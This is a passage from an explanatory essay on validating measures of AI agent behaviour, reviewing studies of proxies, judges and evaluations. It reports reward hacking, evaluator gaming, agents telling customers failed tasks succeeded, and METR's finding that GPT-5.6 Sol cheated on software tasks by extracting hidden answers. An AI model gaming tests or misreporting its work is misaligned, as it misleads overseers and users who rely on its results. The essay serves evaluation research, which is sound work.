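log((score − chance)/(1 − score))

plus a constant, where chance is the score from random guessing. This stretches out differences near the bottom and top of the range, where raw scores bunch together.

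An ordinary analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant ability, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Kearns's model instead produced three main abilities, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that the dominant ability was mostly a stand-in for size. However, when he fitted the transformed scores without size, the three main abilities accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore seems to have broken up the dominant ability, and adding size barely changed the split.

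Kearns also ran a small test of predictive validity. He left out one task at a time, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the weaker 80% of scores on the missing task to forecast the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for forecasts from model size alone, and his method did better on all 19 tasks. A rival method that does not account for task-specific error had an average squared error of 1.47, but the difference from Kearns's result was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single task accounts for about 70% of it. Combining several tests clearly helped to predict another test of the same kind, but it is still unclear whether Kearns's way of combining them is the best one.

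Researchers can also remove a general tendency by subtracting each individual's average. *EviDial* (2026), a study of AI predictions of depression, compared five ways of deciding whether there was enough evidence to assess each of nine symptoms. Decisions about the same symptom by different methods correlated at 0.74, and decisions about different symptoms by the same method at 0.31. After the subtraction, the correlations fell to 0.62 and −0.07. Part of that fall is arithmetic, because deviations from a person's own average must sum to zero. The paper cautions that these correlations don't independently confirm construct validity.

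### What models say about themselves

Questionnaires are an inexpensive way to measure an AI trait. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether models' answers match their behaviour. Earlier studies had used human personality questionnaires, so a poor match might only have meant that human traits don't suit language models. Contreras wrote 300 new items about habits that differ between models, such as adding disclaimers, and gave each item to each of 25 models 30 times.

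The answers formed five scales. For behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 everyday prompts. Three language models acted as judges and rated all the replies, while 151 people rated a sample of 300. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

| Scale | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
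| Deference (withholds its own judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses unclear requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers and offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves hardly matched what people saw. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it as much more guarded.

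Noise in the human ratings explains only part of the gap. Even a perfect self-report could have reached a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the scale, but most of the correlations were far lower. Guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably, correlated negatively with self-report.

Verbosity was a partial exception, though its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also had little relation to the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

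The questionnaire had passed the usual internal checks. Its five scales had reliabilities of at least 0.93 out of 1, and the same five scales reappeared when Contreras split the data in half. High reliability shows that a model answers similar questions consistently, but those answers can still misrepresent its behaviour. Items that asked for agreement with a statement ranked the models in an order unrelated to the one from items that asked for a choice in a scenario, although he wrote both types about the same habits.

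The responsiveness results show how checking one automated measure against another can mislead. A researcher who had only the judges' ratings would have seen a correlation of 0.53 and thought the questionnaire reasonably valid. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but this was one of several tests on only 25 models, so Contreras treats it as suggestive. Perhaps the judges' ratings and the models' self-descriptions both reflect the same idea of what a good assistant sounds like.

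Agreement doesn't carry over from one pair of measures to the next, as many validation arguments assume. If a new score correlates at r with an established one, and the established one correlates at s with the target, then the new score's correlation with the target can be as low as

rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

With r = 0.8 and s = 0.6, this is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so a new cooperation score could correlate strongly with a respectable older one and still be uncorrelated with cooperativeness.

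Twenty prompts are a narrow sample of behaviour, and models may respond differently to a survey than to an ordinary conversation. The results are still a good reason not to validate a cooperation score against a model's own account.

### Levels and effects

All these correlations compare *levels*, meaning whether agents with a higher score also have more of the target. Developers usually need to know about *effects*, or whether a change that raises the score also raises the target. Correlation across agents can't show this, because intervening may break the link between score and target through the causal mechanism behind Goodhart's law.

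Technology companies face this problem in online experiments, where they test a change on a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. The outcome they care about, such as whether people are still customers next year, takes too long to observe, so they base decisions on a quick proxy such as clicks. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes checking such a proxy against past experiments. It measures how well the effects on the proxy and the long-term outcome correlate across experiments, how often they point in the same direction, and whether the proxy is misleading within particular groups of users, called segments.

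A proxy can agree with the target overall and fail in a segment. Suppose developers change the instructions to a group of agents and measure the average change in messages (the proxy) and in food transfers (the target):

| Games | Share of games | Change in messages | Change in transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 80% | +5 | +3 |
| Scarce food | 20% | +5 | −4 |
| All games | 100% | +5 | +1.6 |

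Overall, both messages and transfers rise. But when food is scarce, which is when sharing matters most, the agents talk more and share less. The overall agreement also depends on the mix of games. If scarcity becomes as common as plenty, transfers fall by 0.5 on average, while messages still rise by 5.

Amudala's measure would miss this case. He calls a segment "fragile" if the proxy's effect there has the opposite sign from the long-term effect over all users. Here, messages rise in both segments and transfers rise overall, so neither segment counts as fragile. In the reverse case, messages and transfers both fall in one segment, but transfers rise overall. That segment counts as fragile even though the proxy is right about it. Amudala chose this definition because companies usually make one decision for all users. To find the groups a change harms, researchers should compare the proxy with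 the target inside each segment.

He tried the method on two public datasets. The first had 14 million records from an advertising trial. The best proxy's effects correlated at only 0.42 with the long-term effects but had the right direction in all 50 experiments, and 13% of segments were fragile. The second dataset came from a video service with about 7,000 users. The direction was right in 97% of 30 experiments, but 68% of segments were fragile.

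The high figures for direction are less impressive than they look, because a rule that approved every change without using any data would have been right just as often. The long-term effect was positive in all 50 simulated advertising experiments and in 29 of the 30 simulated video experiments. Amudala made the advertising experiments by dividing one trial into 50 random parts, so every part tested the same treatment.

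The advertising results show that the correlation of effects and their direction can disagree. Early watch time had a correlation of −0.16 with the long-term effects but the right direction every time, while the rate at which videos stall had a correlation of +0.16 but the wrong direction every time. Choosing the proxy with the higher correlation would therefore have meant choosing the stall rate.

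PROXIMA also combines its three measures into a composite, weighting correlation at 0.6 and direction and the absence of fragile segments at 0.2 each. Here the composite gave the same best proxy as correlation alone.

Varied real experiments give better evidence. Amudala cites a Netflix study of 200 experiments, in which predictions from the first 14 days were 95% consistent with outcomes after 63 days, but launch recommendations based on these predictions were right only 79% of the time. The equivalent for AI agents would be to measure how each of many different changes to prompts or training affects both the score and the target.

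### What correlation can rule out

Correlations with other measures are more useful for detecting an invalid score than for confirming a valid one. If a cooperation score correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other cooperation tests, or ranks agents quite differently when a game replaces a questionnaire, there is good reason to doubt that it measures cooperation. Even detecting an invalid score requires enough agents. With 25 independent agents, an observed correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.5, and models from the same developer are not independent.

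A high correlation with other measures makes it unlikely that a score is pure noise. If the measures use several different methods, a shared method is also a less likely explanation for the correlation. But all the measures could still share a bias, and a correlation among finished agents doesn't show what would happen if someone trained an agent to raise the score.

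## What checks against directly observed behaviour can show

Researchers can test whether a cooperation score reflects what agents do by counting events in the logs. If agents with higher scores give away more food and attack less often, the score agrees with counts that involve no weights. Comparing the score with other scores doesn't show whether any of them reflects the agents' behaviour.

A thorough check has seven steps:

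1. Choose and define the events to count before looking at any scores.
2. Write a program that counts them from the logs.
3. Freeze the policy, so that the agent stops learning.
4. Replay it in many games.
5. Compare the counts with a baseline, such as random agents in the same games.
6. Repeat the check at several checkpoints during training.
7. Repeat it after training agents to raise the score.

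The first five steps test the score at one moment. The sixth can reveal decoupling, and the seventh tests the score under optimisation pressure.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer scores an agent's cooperativeness from 0 to 100. A language model reads the record of a game, rates the agent's helpfulness, fairness and tone, and combines the ratings using fixed weights. The developer wants to check the score in a game where four players gather food for 100 turns. The numbers in this example are invented.

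The developer chooses two behaviours to count, transfers and attacks. A transfer is a gift of food to a player who has less than the giver, unless the food comes back within ten turns. An attack is any action that reduces another player's food or health. The score's formula uses neither count. If it did, the score and the counts would agree partly because the score was calculated from them. The developer also writes down a standard that each rise of 15 points in the score should come with at least one more transfer per game and no increase in attacks.

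Two copies of the agent play beside two partners whose behaviour never changes. At each checkpoint, the developer switches off learning and runs 200 games on the same 200 maps. For the baseline, random agents replace the two copies. Training rewards the food the group gathers up to checkpoint 3, and the score after that.

| Policy | Score | Transfers per game | Attacks per game |
|---|---|---|---|
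| Random agents | 25 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 40 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 55 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 70 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| Checkpoint 4 (trained on the score) | 85 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| Checkpoint 5 (trained on the score) | 95 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

The score meets the standard up to checkpoint 3. At checkpoint 4 it rises another 15 points, but transfers rise only 0.3. At checkpoint 5 the score is close to its maximum, while transfers are below their checkpoint 2 level. Attacks remain rare throughout, so a developer who counted only attacks would have missed the failure.

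Some of these differences are too small to trust. If the number of transfers per game has a standard deviation of 3, the standard error is about 0.2 for an average over 200 games and about 0.3 for the difference between two such averages. The rise from 5.8 to 6.1 is about one standard error and could be chance, but the fall from 6.1 to 3.4 is about nine.

On these figures, the developer could use the score to monitor agents trained on something else, but should not train on it for long. This conclusion rests on a single training run. Playing more games would measure these checkpoints more precisely, but only further training runs could show whether the result repeats.

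### Whose skill is it?

Attacks in the example fell from 3.0 per game with random agents to 0.9 at checkpoint 3. The random agents had the same partners, which makes it less likely that the count was low because the partners were good at keeping out of reach. If they were, random agents might also have made only 0.9 attacks per game.

*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of baseline to a hunting game in which two predators chase two prey on a small grid, and either predator can capture prey alone. The study compared agents that learn independently with a centralized method, which learns the value of each combination of a team's moves. It tested both methods for predators and for prey, with three speed settings and two stamina settings, making 24 combinations on each of two grids.

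After 200,000 training episodes, the researchers switched off learning and tested the agents from each training run for 500 episodes. They compared the trained predators with random predators facing the same trained prey, to avoid mistaking the prey's skill, or lack of it, for coordination among the predators. They also paired each predator with a random partner or one from a different training run.

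The random partners make it possible to ask whether two predators gain anything from hunting together. If C is the number of captures per step, A and B are the trained predators and R is a random one, the gain is

(C_AB − C_RR) − (C_AR − C_RR) − (C_BR − C_RR)

Suppose two random predators make 0.02 captures per step, each trained predator makes 0.05 with a random partner, and the trained pair makes 0.08. The pair improves on the random rate by 0.06, and each member improves on it by 0.03 with a random partner, so the gain is 0.06 − 0.03 − 0.03 = 0. The pair catches four times as much as random predators, but only because each member hunts well individually. When the gain is above zero, Atif and colleagues say the pair "beats its parts". They count a pair as coordinating only if it also catches prey together, or flanks them, more often than random predators do.

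On the smaller grid, trained predators made joint catches, with both close to the captured prey, more often than random ones in 20 of the 24 combinations, by up to 42 percentage points. But they flanked prey less than random ones in 21 combinations, mostly approaching from the same side, and the pair outperformed its individual members in only two. Two predators that each chase the nearest prey would produce this pattern. Someone who counted only joint catches would have reported widespread teamwork.

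The researchers set their rules before measuring coordination. To count, a difference had to reach a minimum size, point the same way in at least eight of ten training runs and pass a statistical test. They had also recorded twelve time-stamped predictions, mainly that trained predators would coordinate little, whatever their learning method. The two successful combinations narrowly refuted that main prediction. But when the agents always took their best move, instead of moving at random 10% of the time, both successes disappeared and the prediction held. Without rules fixed in advance, the researchers could easily have reported only the more convenient result.

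Ten training runs were barely enough for this test. With ten runs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/1,024, and correcting for 24 comparisons multiplies it by 24, which gives 0.047. With nine runs, the smallest corrected value would have been 0.094, so no result could have passed, however strong the coordination.

One of the measures also produced false signs of teamwork. It estimated how much one predator's move reveals about the other's in the same situation. On the larger grid, agents often had to choose among several untried actions with equal estimated values. Predators that broke these ties by taking the first action on the list, a move to the right, tended to move alike. In all 12 combinations of method and setting, their moves were more closely related than those of predators that broke ties at random, yet they never met the study's definition of coordination.

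Which learning method looked better depended on the tie rule. When both teams used the same method, independent learners finished episodes sooner in five of six settings under the usual code, in which only they broke ties by taking the first action on the list. Once both methods broke ties at random, the centralized learners finished sooner in five of six. All the trained agents had beaten random opponents, so that check alone did not reveal the problem. In 51% to 82% of the situations they met, the independent learners on the larger grid had never tried the action they rated best. A replay measures whatever the frozen policy does, including behaviour that comes from the code rather than from learning.

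### Provoking a response

A replay with cooperative partners can also leave differences between agents hidden. Consider three agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. One always cooperates, one plays tit-for-tat, and one cooperates until its partner defects and then never cooperates again. With a partner that always cooperates, all three look the same. A researcher can tell them apart by replacing the partner with a script that defects once, in round 6:

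| Agent | Points, cooperative partner | Points, one defection | Cooperative moves in rounds 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 27 | 4 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 29 | 3 |
| Never forgives | 30 | 35 | 0 |

The agent that never forgives earns the most points here because the script goes back to cooperating no matter what the agent does. The number of cooperative moves the agent makes after the defection is more informative than its points.

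In *Coopetition-Gym v1*, Pant and Yu (2026) present a platform of 20 games in which players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. They argue that two learning algorithms with the same average return may react very differently to exploitation or to a partner's failure, and they recommend a "behavioral audit" to expose the difference before anyone deploys the agents.

The audit Pant and Yu ran could not do this. In the first part, they set every player's cooperation to a fixed level, then halved one player's contribution to see whether that player gained while the others lost. They ran this for 18 policies and got the same classifications for all 18. As they acknowledge, the fixed actions had replaced the trained policies' own choices. The second part did not involve trained policies either, because it tested scripted strategies against a baseline in which every player contributed half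 their endowment.

The results describe what happened in the games. In 504 tests, a player that switched abruptly to defection late in the game never gained at its partners' expense. (The published design of 20 games, three random seeds and nine switching points would give 540 tests, which doesn't match the total.) A player that reduced cooperation gradually over the last fifth of the game gained in six of the 20 games, by at most 0.41%.

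These figures help interpret a cooperation score. If an agent gains nothing by defecting late, even a purely selfish agent has reason to cooperate to the end, so cooperation in the final rounds is weak evidence of goodwill. Comparing agents would require returning the trained policies to their roles and scripting only the partner. This test is simpler than the counterfactual measure of cooperation, which needs an equally capable selfish replacement, but it measures only how an agent responds to the situations someone thought to script.

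### Finding out what a judge responds to

At checkpoint 5 in the worked example, the counts show that the score has failed but not why. To find out, the developer can edit the records and score them again. Suppose that rewriting the messages in a neutral tone, without changing any actions, lowers the score from 95 to 62, while deleting the transfers and leaving the messages alone lowers it only to 92. The judge is then responding mostly to tone.

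Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turned this idea into an automatic test. For a language model's answer, they make five versions with a different format, such as bullet points in place of paragraphs, and five with altered wording in the same format. The average fall in the score after each kind of change is its sensitivity. They flag an answer when

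format sensitivity / (format sensitivity + content sensitivity)

exceeds a threshold. For the invented record, with tone in place of format, the ratio is 33/(33 + 3), or 0.92.

In one of the paper's examples, an answer that people rated 7.9 out of 10 had a format sensitivity of 0.08 and a content sensitivity of 0.15, for a ratio of 0.35. Another answer, which people rated 5.1 and the judge rated 8.2, had a format sensitivity of 0.31 and a content sensitivity of −0.12. Its ratio is 1.63, above the paper's stated maximum of 1, because the formula assumes that neither sensitivity is negative and here the content sensitivity is. If the content sensitivity had been −0.4, the ratio would have been negative and the answer would not have been flagged.

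The researchers compared the test's flags with human labels. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that people had labelled as exploiting the score, and *recall* is the share of all cases with that label that the test flagged. In reinforcement learning, where the test altered features such as a simulation's physics, precision was 78.4% and recall was 81.7% over 2,156 episodes. For language models, the paper reports precision of 74.2% and recall of 78.6% over 1,200 answers.

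The figures for language models are probably a little too high, because they are identical to those for the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. The averages over all eight are about 72% for precision and 76% for recall. Precision would also be lower where exploitation is rarer. People had labelled about 17% of these answers as exploiting the judge. If the share were 5%, the paper's recall and its false-alarm rate of 6.2% would imply a precision of about 40%, so most flags would be wrong.

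Akter and colleagues also report a median warning of three checkpoints, out of ten in a run, before people noticed a decline. They count a decline as noticed once human raters prefer the model's answers less than half the time. In the training runs they describe, the warning came from a companion detector that tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings. With GPT-4 as the judge, this correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 during training, and the detector triggered at the fourth checkpoint. The researchers say that monitoring needs no new human labels after an initial calibration, but they collected human preferences at all ten checkpoints in these experiments, so it is unclear how well this detector would work without them.

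The choice of edits limits what the test can show. The edits paraphrased an answer or extracted its key information, and they had to keep the meaning nearly the same. A good judge's scores should hardly change after a faithful paraphrase, so low content sensitivity doesn't show that the judge ignores content. Introducing a factual error, or deleting a transfer as in the invented record, would be a clearer test.

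### Failures that averages conceal

Between checkpoints 3 and 4 in the worked example, average transfers per game rose slightly, from 5.8 to 6.1. That average could hide a serious change. Transfers might have risen by two on 130 of the 200 maps, fallen by four on 50 and stayed the same on the other 20. Because the developer reused the maps, they can compare results map by map and see what the 50 with fewer transfers have in common.

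In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) trained small language models, about the size of GPT-2 (2019), on a learned reward and had two larger models judge how helpful their answers were. For each of 64 prompts, he compared the answers from successive checkpoints and labelled a change as reward hacking if the learned reward rose while the main judge's rating fell.

In three of 12 training settings, the averages at each checkpoint never showed reward hacking, although some individual prompts did. A developer who looked only at the averages in these settings would have had no reason to examine those prompts. In one of the three, 12 of 128 changes (9.4%) showed the reward-hacking pattern. Across all 12 settings, 38 of the 64 prompts showed it more than once.

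Some of these cases may be noise, however. The setting with the most reward hacking had 256 changes, of which 120 involved clear movement in both the reward and the main judge's rating:

| | Judge's rating rose | Judge's rating fell |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rose | 26 | 37 |
| Reward fell | 30 | 27 |

If the reward and the rating had moved independently, about 34 of the 120 changes would have fallen in the top right cell, only slightly fewer than the 37 observed. With many prompts and several checkpoints, some prompts would also show the pattern repeatedly by chance alone.

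A researcher could also measure a baseline by drawing two sets of answers from the same checkpoint, grading both, and counting how often the pattern appears with no training between them. Only the excess over that rate would be evidence that training caused the failures. Researchers can still use the individual cases to decide which answers to read first.

### Who decides what happened?

Counting transfers is easy if the game records them. Other events need somebody to decide what happened, and the decision can change the result.

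*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studies one serious kind of misclassification, in which a judge passes an agent that has failed. In the paper's customer-service tasks, a program can check the outcome directly by comparing the final database with the correct one. The paper's method, RubricForge, uses these known outcomes to improve the judge's instructions. A language model receives the runs that the judge misclassified, along with the true results, and is asked to write better criteria. The judge then applies these criteria, unchanged, to new tasks without access to the database.

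The test set contained 52 failed runs and ten successful ones. A judge with generic instructions passed nine of the failures, and the RubricForge judge passed six. This is a reduction of one third, though the paper describes it as "about half as often".

The two judges disagreed on three runs, all airline tasks, and the generic judge passed all three. In one, the booking system returned the error "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. In another, the agent described the savings from downgrading some tickets but never made the change. In the third, it promised an immediately available certificate without verifying the order. In each case the log contained better evidence than the agent's final message.

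The overall difference in agreement with the database was not statistically significant (p = 0.248). It could not have been, because the judges disagreed only three times, and even if they were equally good, all three disagreements would favour the same judge one time in four. The sample was too small to show whether the improvement would last.

A low rate of false passes isn't enough to make a judge useful, either. A judge that marked every run as a failure would have no false passes and would be right 84% of the time on this test. The RubricForge judge passed eight runs, six of which had failed. The other two were the only ones it passed of the ten successful runs, no more than the generic judge did. Nobody trained an agent to satisfy the new criteria, so the seventh step of the procedure has not been done.

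Classification can change a headline result even more when agents cheat. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Its main measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that the model often cheated, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

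METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same runs therefore produced values that differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on how cheating was treated. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, of which four succeed honestly, three fail and three involve cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those attempts are excluded, and 70% if they count as successes. A time horizon can change much more than a success rate because it depends on where a fitted curve crosses 50%, and there may be few tasks near that point to constrain the curve.

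Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, so it isn't a neutral choice. Counting cheating as failure is METR's usual practice and makes sense for measuring honest success, though a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the score the model would get if nobody looked at the runs. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, and all three depend on which cheating it detected.

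A cooperation score requires similar decisions, such as whether hitting an ally by accident counts as an attack and whether a gift in return for protection counts as a transfer. If two people classified a sample of events independently, their disagreements would show how often such decisions are in doubt. Publishing the result under each reasonable definition, as METR did, shows how much the choice of definition changes it.

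### Rare events and imperfect counts

Some of the most important events are rare. Suppose an agent makes a serious attack once in 200 games on average. A test of 200 games has a 37% chance of containing no attacks. If a researcher sees no attacks in n independent games, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, which is 1.5% after 200 games. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a policy that attacks once in 200 games and one that attacks once in 100, a researcher needs about 4,700 games with each policy.

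The number of different situations matters as well as the number of runs. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are designed to take 16 hours or more. Running those five tasks many times would measure performance on them more precisely, but would still provide weak evidence about long tasks in general.

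Directly observed behaviour is also a proxy. Most of the predators' joint catches were not teamwork, although they looked like it and were easy to count. In the food game, an agent might make transfers only to players that could otherwise attack it. Counting several kinds of event and reading some of the logs make such mistakes easier to notice. If a developer starts training on the number of transfers, that number comes under optimisation pressure, and checking it requires other observables that training doesn't use.

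Finally, a validation can itself produce a composite score. Pant and Yu based four of their games on real business relationships and awarded points for how well each simulation reproduced the documented history. A simulation of Samsung and Sony's joint venture to make LCD screens earned 59 of 60 points, the alliance between Renault and Nissan 49 of 60, the Apache web server project 52 of 60 and Apple's App Store 48 of 55. These scores range from 82% to 98%, but the percentages are shares of points, not the probability that a simulation will predict a new event correctly. The comparison with history is also not fully independent, because the simulations used estimates from the historical record of how much the companies depended on each other.

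The totals have changed between publications. In *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, Pant and Yu (2026) had earlier given the App Store simulation 43 of 51 "applicable" points, or 84%, and cited 58 of 60 for the Samsung–Sony case. The later App Store result had four more applicable points, but the simulation earned five more, so either at least one old point was graded differently or the simulation had changed. Excluding points as inapplicable also raises the percentage. Out of 60, the total used in the other three cases, the two App Store results would be 72% and 80%. A list of the individual points would show which parts of the history the simulation failed to reproduce.
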